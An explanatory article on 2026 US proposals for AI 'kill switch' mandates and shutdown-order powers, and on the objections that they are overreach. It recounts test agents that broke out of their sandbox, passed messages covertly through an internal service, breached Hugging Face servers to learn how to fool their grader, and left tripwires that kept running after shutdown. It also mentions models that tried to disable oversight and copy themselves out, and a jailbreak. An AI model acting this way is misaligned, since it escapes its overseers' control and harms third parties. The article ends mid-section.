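# Objections to mandatory AI shutdown powers and the dispute over the phrase "kill switch"

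## What an AI shutdown mandate is and what "overreach" can mean

An AI shutdown mandate is a law that requires the company that built an AI system to keep a means of stopping it in an emergency, or that gives a government official the authority to order the stop. In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed both for the most capable systems. The press and several sponsors call this a "kill switch", while opponents call it overreach. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create both the requirement and the authority, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

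### How a hosted model runs and how a company stops it

The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which are usually very expensive to train. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running it is called "inference". The hardware combines a user's input with the weights to compute an answer. When the model works as an agent, the output is an action, such as opening a web page or executing code, which the surrounding software carries out.

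Many frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the company's servers run inference and return the result. Because customers never hold the weights, the company can stop the model remotely. It can close one account, refuse all requests, or halt inference altogether. It can also throttle the model, reducing its speed, computing power or user access while leaving it running. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the "kill switch" is a set of technical processes for disabling or slowing a model, rather than a physical switch.

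Shutting a model down in this sense leaves it intact. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights, so the model could return to service later.

Stopping a model at the server does not reverse a payment that an agent has already made or remove a program that the agent left on someone else's computer. It also does not stop copies of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on machines that the developer does not control. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point pointed out that AI now runs on phones, laptops and data center networks, and that "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". That is a serious problem for switching off AI in general, but much less of a problem for stopping one hosted model,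 because its developer knows which servers run it.

### Four things that share one name

In the simplest sense, a kill switch is a company's own off switch, used when the company chooses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used one in July 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems. It stopped test runs and quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nothing currently requires developers to keep such a switch in working order, according to the bill sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Several large companies have agreed to show new models to US authorities before release, but DW noted that this commitment is voluntary and does not require them to have a switch.

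A capability mandate requires AI companies to have a shutdown switch but leaves them in control of it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed one in his AI Emergency Button Act. He said companies would remain responsible for activating the switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

An order power moves the decision to an official. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or stop its system after certain serious incidents. The bill also contains a capability mandate, and even its supporters conflate the two. In the sponsors' release, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cited a poll in which 86% of voters backed requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. On the same page, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that supports the bill, described giving the government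 power to shut systems down as something "Americans overwhelmingly support". He may have had other polling in mind, but a voter can want every developer to have a shutdown capability without wanting the Secretary to have the power to order its use.

Finally, officials can use a law written for another purpose to take a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, restricting access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, argued in an op-ed that without defined thresholds and milder options, there is nothing between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around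 the world". If Congress rejects a new power to order shutdowns, the government keeps whatever authority it can find in older statutes, and objections to the new power have to be weighed against that.

### Four meanings of "overreach"

"Overreach" is as loose a term as "kill switch", and critics use it for at least four complaints. A government act may lack legal authority because no statute or constitutional provision gives the official that power. It may violate rights, such as free speech or a fair hearing, even if a statute authorizes it. It may be disproportionate, meaning that it cannot achieve its aim, that a milder measure would achieve the same aim, or that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Finally, it may require judgments that officials are not competent to make, even if the act is lawful and well meant.

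Actual objections often concern only one of these. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, questioned the government's competence in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), saying it would be "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law promptly against a cyber intrusion and far more likely to use it wrongly. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was worried about breadth, which is a matter of proportion. Anews reported that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis.

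A hypothetical case shows how an order can overreach in only one of the four senses. Suppose a statute lets the Secretary of Homeland Security take any measure she chooses when a hosted model disobeys an instruction to stop. A model working as an agent for an electric utility does so, and after a prompt hearing she orders the developer to shut the model down everywhere for thirty days. The statute gives her the authority, and the courts find that the order infringes no rights. Her engineers have read the logs correctly and traced the fault to the way this one utility set up its agent. She ordered the wider shutdown to be thorough, and hospitals and thousands of businesses lost the model as well. The order has no other fault, but it is disproportionate because suspending the utility's account would have ended the danger.

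Changing one fact would change the verdict. If the statute had allowed only the suspension of accounts, the same order would have lacked authority. If the Secretary had refused a hearing that the Constitution required, the order would have violated a right. If the fault had been in the weights and endangered every customer, but her engineers had misread the logs and recommended a general shutdown for a bad reason, the measure would have fitted the danger only by luck, and the complaint would be about competence.

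The remedies differ too. Congress can grant missing authority by passing a law, but a statute does not cure a violation of the Constitution, and a right of appeal does not improve an agency's technical skill. Careful drafting can also combine two of the complaints. The U.S. House bill authorizes only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, so a disproportionate order would also be unauthorized, and the company could challenge it in court on that ground.

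### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The event that made the 2026 bills urgent began as a test of the hacking ability of OpenAI's models. OpenAI measures this ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switches off some of its usual safeguards so that the results reflect the model's full ability.

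In July, agents escaped onto the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

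Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It knew an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had blamed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the intrusion. In a fuller account on August 26, OpenAI attributed it mainly to a research model that it had never meant to release, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. The same day, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents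 that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them.

Thierer told Reason in July that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Later evidence does not fit that description well. OpenAI had directed the agents to solve exercises inside a sandbox, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. In this debate, that counts as a loss of control, meaning that an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even though the goal here was only a test score. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public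 information from their text, though they said they had marked any redaction important to their conclusions.

The most telling date for the argument over shutdown powers is June 27, almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. A monitoring tool raised an alert that day, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. OpenAI acknowledged that the on-call staff said the run did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a month earlier, another internal team had seen agents use the message board and gain forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

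OpenAI therefore had an off switch and a reason to use it, but its staff misjudged the reason. A law that only required the company to have a switch would have changed nothing that day. A government power to order a shutdown might have, but only if officials had known what was happening inside a private test and understood it better than the company's responders did. Even a prompt shutdown might have left some processes running. Wijk and colleagues describe automated tripwires, set up by agents, that sent information back to the message board after the agent concerned had finished.

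Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The news had pushed lawmakers already uneasy about the hacking abilities of new models to demand stricter rules, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the draft on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything publicly, which undercuts the complaint, relayed by Reason, that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The sponsors gave two reasons for the bill, the breach and the export controls on Anthropic, and only the export controls were public knowledge by July 13. The breach drew attention to a bill that had already been drafted. It is also an awkward example for the bill, which covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing"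 and systems offered to third parties. Broadband Breakfast observed that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

### Proposals and orders by date

- **June 2010:** Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that its critics nicknamed the "internet kill switch".
- **September 29, 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down fully.
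- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and lifted them later the same month.
- **July 23, 2026:** Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the House.
- **September 15, 2026:** Members of both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards for controlling AI agents, as ITPro reported.
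- **September 16, 2026:** Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, and Paul objected, which blocked it.
- **September 24, 2026:** Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a House bill that is also called the AI Emergency Button Act.

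## What the AI Kill Switch Act would require and allow

The AI Kill Switch Act would add its capability mandate and its order power to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 in one new section. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

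The text on Lieu's website is the July 13 draft, written ten days before the bill was introduced. The official record of the House bill, H.R. 9917, has the same short title and statement of purpose, and an unofficial tracker's summary lists the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties. The substance therefore seems to have stayed the same, but individual words may have changed, and several disputes about the bill depend on individual words.

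### Which systems and companies the bill covers

An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. What the developer paid does not matter, so the same threshold applies to companies that own their chips and companies that rent them. The amount of computing a developer can use before reaching the threshold depends on cloud prices. If prices fell by half, the developer could use twice as much. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids this by counting calculations. It covers models whose training took more than 100 septillion operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

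A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have taken in at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the preceding calendar year. An entity that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

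TechTarget expected the revenue test to limit the bill to major AI developers and systems builders. A systems builder, such as a software firm that sells an assistant built on a model it rents from another company, could meet all three conditions even though it could switch off only its own product and not the underlying model.

Whether the law covers a new model at release depends on what "such technology" means. If it means a single model, that model has to earn $500 million in a calendar year before the law applies to its operator the following year. A company could release a model in April 2027, earn $900 million from it by December and replace it in January, and the law would not apply during the months the model was in use. If the phrase means all the covered systems a company sells, last year's revenue from older models brings a new one under the law on the day of its release.

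The definition's use of the singular "a covered technology" favors reading it as referring to a particular model. But the Dictionary Act, which sets default rules for reading federal statutes, lets a singular noun include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise, and it would make little sense for a safety law to exclude every new model. SB 53 also has a $500 million test, but it avoids this ambiguity by counting all of the developer's annual revenue.

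Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The draft does not exempt them by name, but it probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights, because a download is neither an interface nor a hosted service. It would seem to cover a company that publishes weights and also earns $500 million from hosting the same model, at least for the copies on the company's own servers.

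Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary "shall update by rule" the definitions of covered entity and covered technology. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security, the systems' capabilities and deployment, how developers release their weights, and anything else that seems relevant. The draft sets no minimum for the thresholds, so a later Secretary could try to bring in a company with $50 million in revenue. The draft itself defines the relevant security incidents, and the yearly power to redefine terms does not extend to them, although Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the bill covers.

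### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would have the same 90 days to write the capability mandate. Its rule would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical means to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

Throttling is not on that list. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors promised a duty to maintain the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Anadolu Agency also reported that companies would have to be able to reduce computing power and disable individual capabilities. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, the Secretary "shall consider" requiring those milder measures, along with moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, but could lawfully leave the milder measures out of the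 rule. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The Act would require a company to be able to suspend an account that it "or the Secretary" has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a breach of the company's own terms of service. These grounds go well beyond emergencies, since someone can breach terms of service without endangering anyone. But no clause obliges the company to suspend an account merely because the Secretary has identified it.

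The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. These are due 180 days after enactment, so they could come out three months after the binding rule.

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. If the bill had been in force and covered the breach, the company could have waited until August 4 to report it. To respond sooner, the Secretary would need to hear from another source, such as the victim, or use the bill's subpoena power to obtain documents and testimony. The sponsors said that the reports would let "us" learn from failures, but the draft exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from federal and state freedom of information laws, so officials would do most of the learning.

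### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident". The draft recognizes four kinds, and all of them must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The four incidents are:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
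- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues an unintended goal

Only the clause on unintended conduct has a harm threshold, which is hard to reconcile with how the sponsors and the press presented the bill. The sponsors' announcement was about systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reported that the department could act when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm".

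Suppose a retailer's customer service agent runs on a covered model. The retailer wants fair settlements and caps refunds at $50, but the agent starts optimizing only for closing complaints quickly, rewrites the cap and refunds one customer $90. The draft lists "altering operational rules" without authorization as an example of loss of control, and the list is not exhaustive. The Secretary could therefore issue an order over a $40 loss.

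There is a sound reason to leave harm out of the other three definitions. A system may start hiding its actions from a monitor weeks before anyone gets hurt, and a power that applied only once ten people had died would come too late. The sponsors could also point out that they spoke of systems that *can* cause catastrophic harm, and that $100 million of computing power is a rough proxy for that ability. But the proxy measures the model, not the event, and the refund agent may run on the same model as an agent that attacks a power grid. In the refund case, the rule that an order must be proportionate restrains the Secretary.

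Concealment counts only when it is "by such technology", but the sabotage clause has no such limit. An employee who blocked a lawful shutdown, or a hacker who jammed the command, would apparently trigger the power to issue orders even if the AI had done nothing wrong.

### What the Secretary could order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto it. The Secretary may then require proportionate action, which "may include" any of the actions that companies must be able to carry out. Because this wording doesn't exclude other actions, the Secretary could order a company to throttle a model even if no rule had ever required the company to be able to do so.

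The company would carry out the order itself. The bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's telemetry (the records of its operation), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary would also have to report the order to Congress, though the draft sets no deadline.

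The draft also sets no time limit on the order and does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

Some supporters have described a wider power than this. In the sponsors' announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu told CNBC that the government needed the ability to shut down a finished model that "might have some sort of really bad catastrophic risk". Under the draft, however, an order requires a determination that an incident "has occurred". The words "credible risk" appear only in the list of things to consider when writing the capability mandate, so they could affect what controls a company must build but do not authorize an order.

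Sabotage, concealment and loss of control can all count as incidents before anyone gets hurt. But if CISA's engineers discovered that a hosted model would help any user plan an attack on a water system, and nobody had tried it yet, the Secretary could not order anything because no incident would have occurred. The Secretary may ask the Attorney General to go to court when a violation is "about to occur", but that means a violation of the statute, and offering a dangerous model does not violate it.

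### An order on the calendar

Under the bill, a company ordered to stop inference on its main model would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, for example because it thought the Secretary had misread the evidence. The petition would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days from the filing to decide, and the petition would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond by then. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit to review it.

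If the company refused to comply from the start, it could owe up to $20 million a day. The last column below shows the maximum, counting full days.

| 9 a.m. on | Step under the draft | Maximum penalty for refusing from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, November 1 | The company receives the order | $0 |
| Wednesday, November 3 | The time for petitioning the Secretary ends | $40 million |
| Monday, November 8 | The Secretary's silence becomes a refusal | $140 million |
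| Friday, November 26 | No step falls due | $500 million |
| Friday, December 31 | The last day to petition the court | $1.2 billion |

By day 25, the maximum penalty equals the entire yearly revenue that brings the smallest covered company under the law.

The company has 60 days to go to court, counted from the order, not the refusal, so on November 8 it has 53 days left. The draft does not require it to seek reconsideration first, and its lawyers could file on the afternoon of November 1. They could also ask the judges to suspend the order during the case, as federal appeals courts can generally do with agency orders. But the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision, so a company that obeyed the order could have its main product offline for months while it waited.

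Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, then weigh the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability, record and good faith, and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. Breaches of the other duties, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, would carry a penalty of at most $2 million a day.

Under another clause, a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If the company tries to obey an order on November 1, finds that its off switch does not work, and repairs it on November 30, then on a literal reading it owes nothing. This may be a drafting mistake, since the purpose of the law is to ensure that the off switch works.

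### Whether the bill would have covered the OpenAI breach

The draft bill does not fit well with either the OpenAI breach or the dispute over Anthropic's models, although its sponsors said in their announcement that it "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

On an ordinary reading, the bill would not have covered the OpenAI breach, because it happened during what OpenAI called "an internal evaluation", as Roll Call reported. Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach was a warning about what advanced systems could do, but would not necessarily have activated the law.

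A government lawyer could argue that "outside of" testing refers to where the conduct took place. Hugging Face's production servers were not part of OpenAI's test. The definition of red-teaming supports this argument, since it requires "a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define.

OpenAI had never offered customers the research model that it held mainly responsible for the breach, so the bill may not cover that model. If "such technology" means the particular model, OpenAI was not a covered entity with respect to it. If the phrase means all of a company's covered systems, OpenAI could qualify through the models it sells, and the research model would then count as covered technology if its development had used enough computing power. The bill therefore applies to that model's part in the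 breach only if CISA or a court reads both phrases broadly.

Even then, an order would have stopped little, because the attack had ended about a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The Secretary could have helped most by making sure the company preserved its records.

The bill was drafted before Hugging Face's disclosure, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out, which may explain the poor fit. But Broadband Breakfast was still quoting the testing exclusion as part of H.R. 9917 in late November, and by then the mismatch had become more awkward. Lieu had argued in August that Congress should act this year because models were already hacking other companies without authorization. A CNBC report reproduced by his office added that Anthropic's and Meta's models had done so too, also during cybersecurity tests.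 The same exclusion could put those cases outside the bill.

Some exclusion for testing makes sense. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, supported the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Testers set out to provoke this behavior, and companies would have a reason to test less if every such result were a covered incident. Congress could protect ordinary testing and still cover the Hugging Face breach by ending the exclusion once a system's actions affect computers outside the test.

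### Whether the bill would have covered Anthropic's models

The Anthropic case fits even less well. The Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5, then three days old, do what its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The jailbroken model could identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them, according to Anthropic's account in Roll Call.

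On the most natural reading, finding the jailbreak was not a covered incident. It did not involve sabotage of a shutdown or concealment from a monitor, and it did not cause ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbroken model does what its user asks, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. Also, researchers found the flaw while probing the model, which looks much like structured testing.

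The best argument for coverage starts from the definition of loss of control, which depends on what the "developer or operator" intended, not on what the user wanted. Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to help users exploit software, so a model that does this is, in a sense, pursuing an unintended goal. The draft also gives the example of a system "altering" its safety restrictions without authorization, but here a user got around the restrictions and the system did not alter them. If every successful jailbreak counted as loss of control, the Secretary could issue an order whenever a user talked a covered model into breaking a rule. Coverage would also require that someone had used the jailbreak outside a test. The case for coverage would be much clearer if criminals had used it to cause $100 million in damage, since Anthropic plainly did not intend that.

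The revenue test is another obstacle. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If "such technology" means the individual model, Fable 5 could not have made Anthropic a covered entity before January 2027. If revenue from earlier models counts, Anthropic could have qualified on the day it released Fable 5.

The sponsors complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Under their draft, an official with the same worry would probably have to use one again, because the draft does not authorize an order against a model that is merely dangerous or poorly guarded, and it leaves the export laws in place.

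### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 was still in committee at the end of November 2026. Its 12 cosponsors were ten Democrats and two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame duck session, between the November election and January 3, 2027, when a new Congress convenes. If it does not become law by then, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again.

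Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee have introduced four AI security bills of their own, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, with no power to regulate. Another would help federal agencies monitor the AI agents on their own networks and shut them off if necessary. As ExecutiveGov describes them, none of the four would let the department order a developer to shut down its model.

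The bill's prospects in the House may improve in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, and Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation. But 56 votes are four short of the number needed to end a Senate filibuster, and the president would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

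Lieu's bill will also compete with two other proposals. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI oversight bill. Her outline would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies, with inspectors who could order emergency shutdowns. If weak safeguards alone could justify an order, Trahan's version would come closer to the Anthropic case than Lieu's bill does.

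## Whether requiring an off switch is overreach if the company controls it

Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models, but would not give the government power to order a shutdown. According to Anews, he told the Senate that anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch, which the company would control. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* described the switches as ways to slow or halt AI agents, so the ability to slow a model might meet the requirement.

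Leaving the decision with the company removes much of the case for calling the law overreach. Officials could not use the switch against a company they disliked, and they would not have to judge during an emergency whether a model had become dangerous. Congress has also long required safety features in products, such as seat belts in cars. The remaining dispute is mostly over which systems would need a switch and whether having one would do enough good to justify the burden.

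### The Senate exchange of September 16

Kennedy brought the bill to the Senate floor on September 16 and asked for unanimous consent to advance it, which lets the Senate skip its usual stages, including debate and a recorded vote, unless even one senator objects. In an April debate about other bills, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a senator complained that Rand Paul was the only senator opposing a measure nicknamed the "Spy Fridge" bill. The senator offered to let one of Paul's own bills pass if Paul gave way, and warned that both would fail if Paul objected.

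Paul objected to Kennedy's request too. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action further. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", The New York Sun reported.

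The New York Sun also wrote that Paul had "officially killed" Kennedy's attempt to mandate kill switches, which overstates what happened. Paul only blocked a request to skip the ordinary process. The Senate did not vote on the merits, and Kennedy could still repeat the request or seek an ordinary vote.

Passing the bill the ordinary way did not look any easier. Kennedy told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill or on two rivals, Senator Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley's AI safety bill. The public may be more receptive, since the poll Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited asked about a guaranteed shutdown capability,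 which is closer to Kennedy's proposal than to the power to issue orders that Lieu proposed.

Eight days after the exchange, Representative Kean introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. It would require AI developers "to install an emergency kill switch", according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The two texts may differ despite the shared name, and Kean's bill would still need to pass the Senate. Both bills, like Lieu's, will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first.

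### Whether Congress understands the technology well enough

Paul's premise that Congress knows too little about AI is persuasive for only some of the things a switch might have to do. Engineers already know how to make a hosted model stop answering, even without a theory of how the model works. Anthropic suspended two models for all its customers in June, and OpenAI halted its test runs in July.

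Kennedy's worst case is much harder to address. He warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable versions of themselves, could put a model beyond effective human control. Such a model might copy its weights to another company's servers before anyone used the switch, or hide that it was still running. There is no accepted test of whether a switch would work against a system more capable than the engineers who built it.

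Senators Paul and Kennedy partly meant different things by an off switch. If the Act required a developer to guarantee control over any future system, Paul would be right that Congress was legislating ahead of the science. If it required only the ability to stop copies on servers the developer controls, his premise, even if true, would be no reason to vote against the bill. That narrower requirement would also do less about the danger Kennedy described.

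### Whether the mandate would reach doctors and search engines

Paul called the mandate open-ended and warned that it could affect search engines and medical applications. Its reach depends on the definition of an "advanced AI model", and neither senator gave one in his reported remarks. Other bills show how Congress could write a narrow definition. The AI Kill Switch Act bases its definition on the cost of computing power and the revenue from the technology. Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. California's SB 53 uses the same number.

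Suppose a software company spends $2 million training a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The AI Kill Switch Act would begin to apply at a computing cost of $100 million, so a comparable definition in Kennedy's bill would not cover the company. If Kennedy's bill instead covered any software that learns from data and makes recommendations, the company would need an off switch, and Paul's objection would be correct.

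Now suppose the company trains nothing and sends each prescription to a frontier model that it rents from a large developer. Under a definition based on training, the developer would need the switch, and the doctor and the hospital wouldn't have to build anything. But if the developer used the switch at two in the afternoon, every hospital that relied on the checker might lose it at once. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that losing a model could disrupt workflows "overnight", and that a switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards".

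That danger already exists, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model without any new law. A mandate might make withdrawal somewhat more likely by making it easier. But the medical example is a better argument for requiring hospitals to have a backup than for letting developers go without an off switch.

Search engines are a closer case. Google, for instance, puts answers from its own frontier models above its ordinary search results, so a capability mandate could apply to part of a search engine even under a narrow definition. The company would need to be able to turn off the generated answers, but it could leave the links running. Paul would be right that the law covered search, but wrong that this made it open-ended.

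A narrow definition would leave other requirements unclear. If the law says only that a model must have a "kill switch", a developer cannot tell whether it must stop the model within a minute or a day, or whether it must also stop programs that the model's agents have left running elsewhere, such as the tripwires in the OpenAI incident. A developer that stopped its model but missed such programs might think it had complied, while a regulator disagreed. Congress could fix this by listing the required functions, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, and by requiring regular tests.

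A shutdown law would also have to deal with open-weight models. Requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would effectively ban them from publishing weights, which is a serious restriction to impose indirectly. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting its shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Kennedy spoke of companies that "sell" models, which might leave out a developer that gives its weights away.

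### Haste and the offer of a study

The day after he blocked the request, Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry from the Senate floor in a single day would be "crazy", Fox News reported. He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the structure of any regulation first.

This is a strong complaint about procedure. In a hearing, somebody would probably have asked what counted as an advanced model, and a committee could have written the answer into the bill. The conservative site Townhall sided with Paul in Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (2026), whose full headline adds that he was right to block it.

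Past events also give some support to Kennedy's reply about delay. Fox News noted that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had met lawmakers and technology executives three years earlier to outline a plan for AI, and that Congress had since put no guardrails on AI development. A new study with no deadline could end the same way. Paul could have addressed this concern by offering a date for a vote on whatever the committee recommended. To address Paul's concern, Kennedy could have taken the bill through an existing committee, although Republicans' lack of interest might have kept it there.

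Paul's objection does not show that he opposes all AI regulation. In June 2025 he opposed a proposal to block enforcement of states' AI laws for ten years, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). He may want to leave states free to regulate without liking their regulations, but his position is at least compatible with accepting a narrower bill after hearings.

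Hasty rules can also hold back innovation, and Kennedy said he wanted to balance innovation with public safety. If a company hosts its own models, a rule that only requires it to have an off switch would probably cost it little, because it needs many of the same controls to close abusive accounts and withdraw faulty versions. Requiring the company to prove that the switch works against a hostile model would cost far more.

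### What the mandate would add

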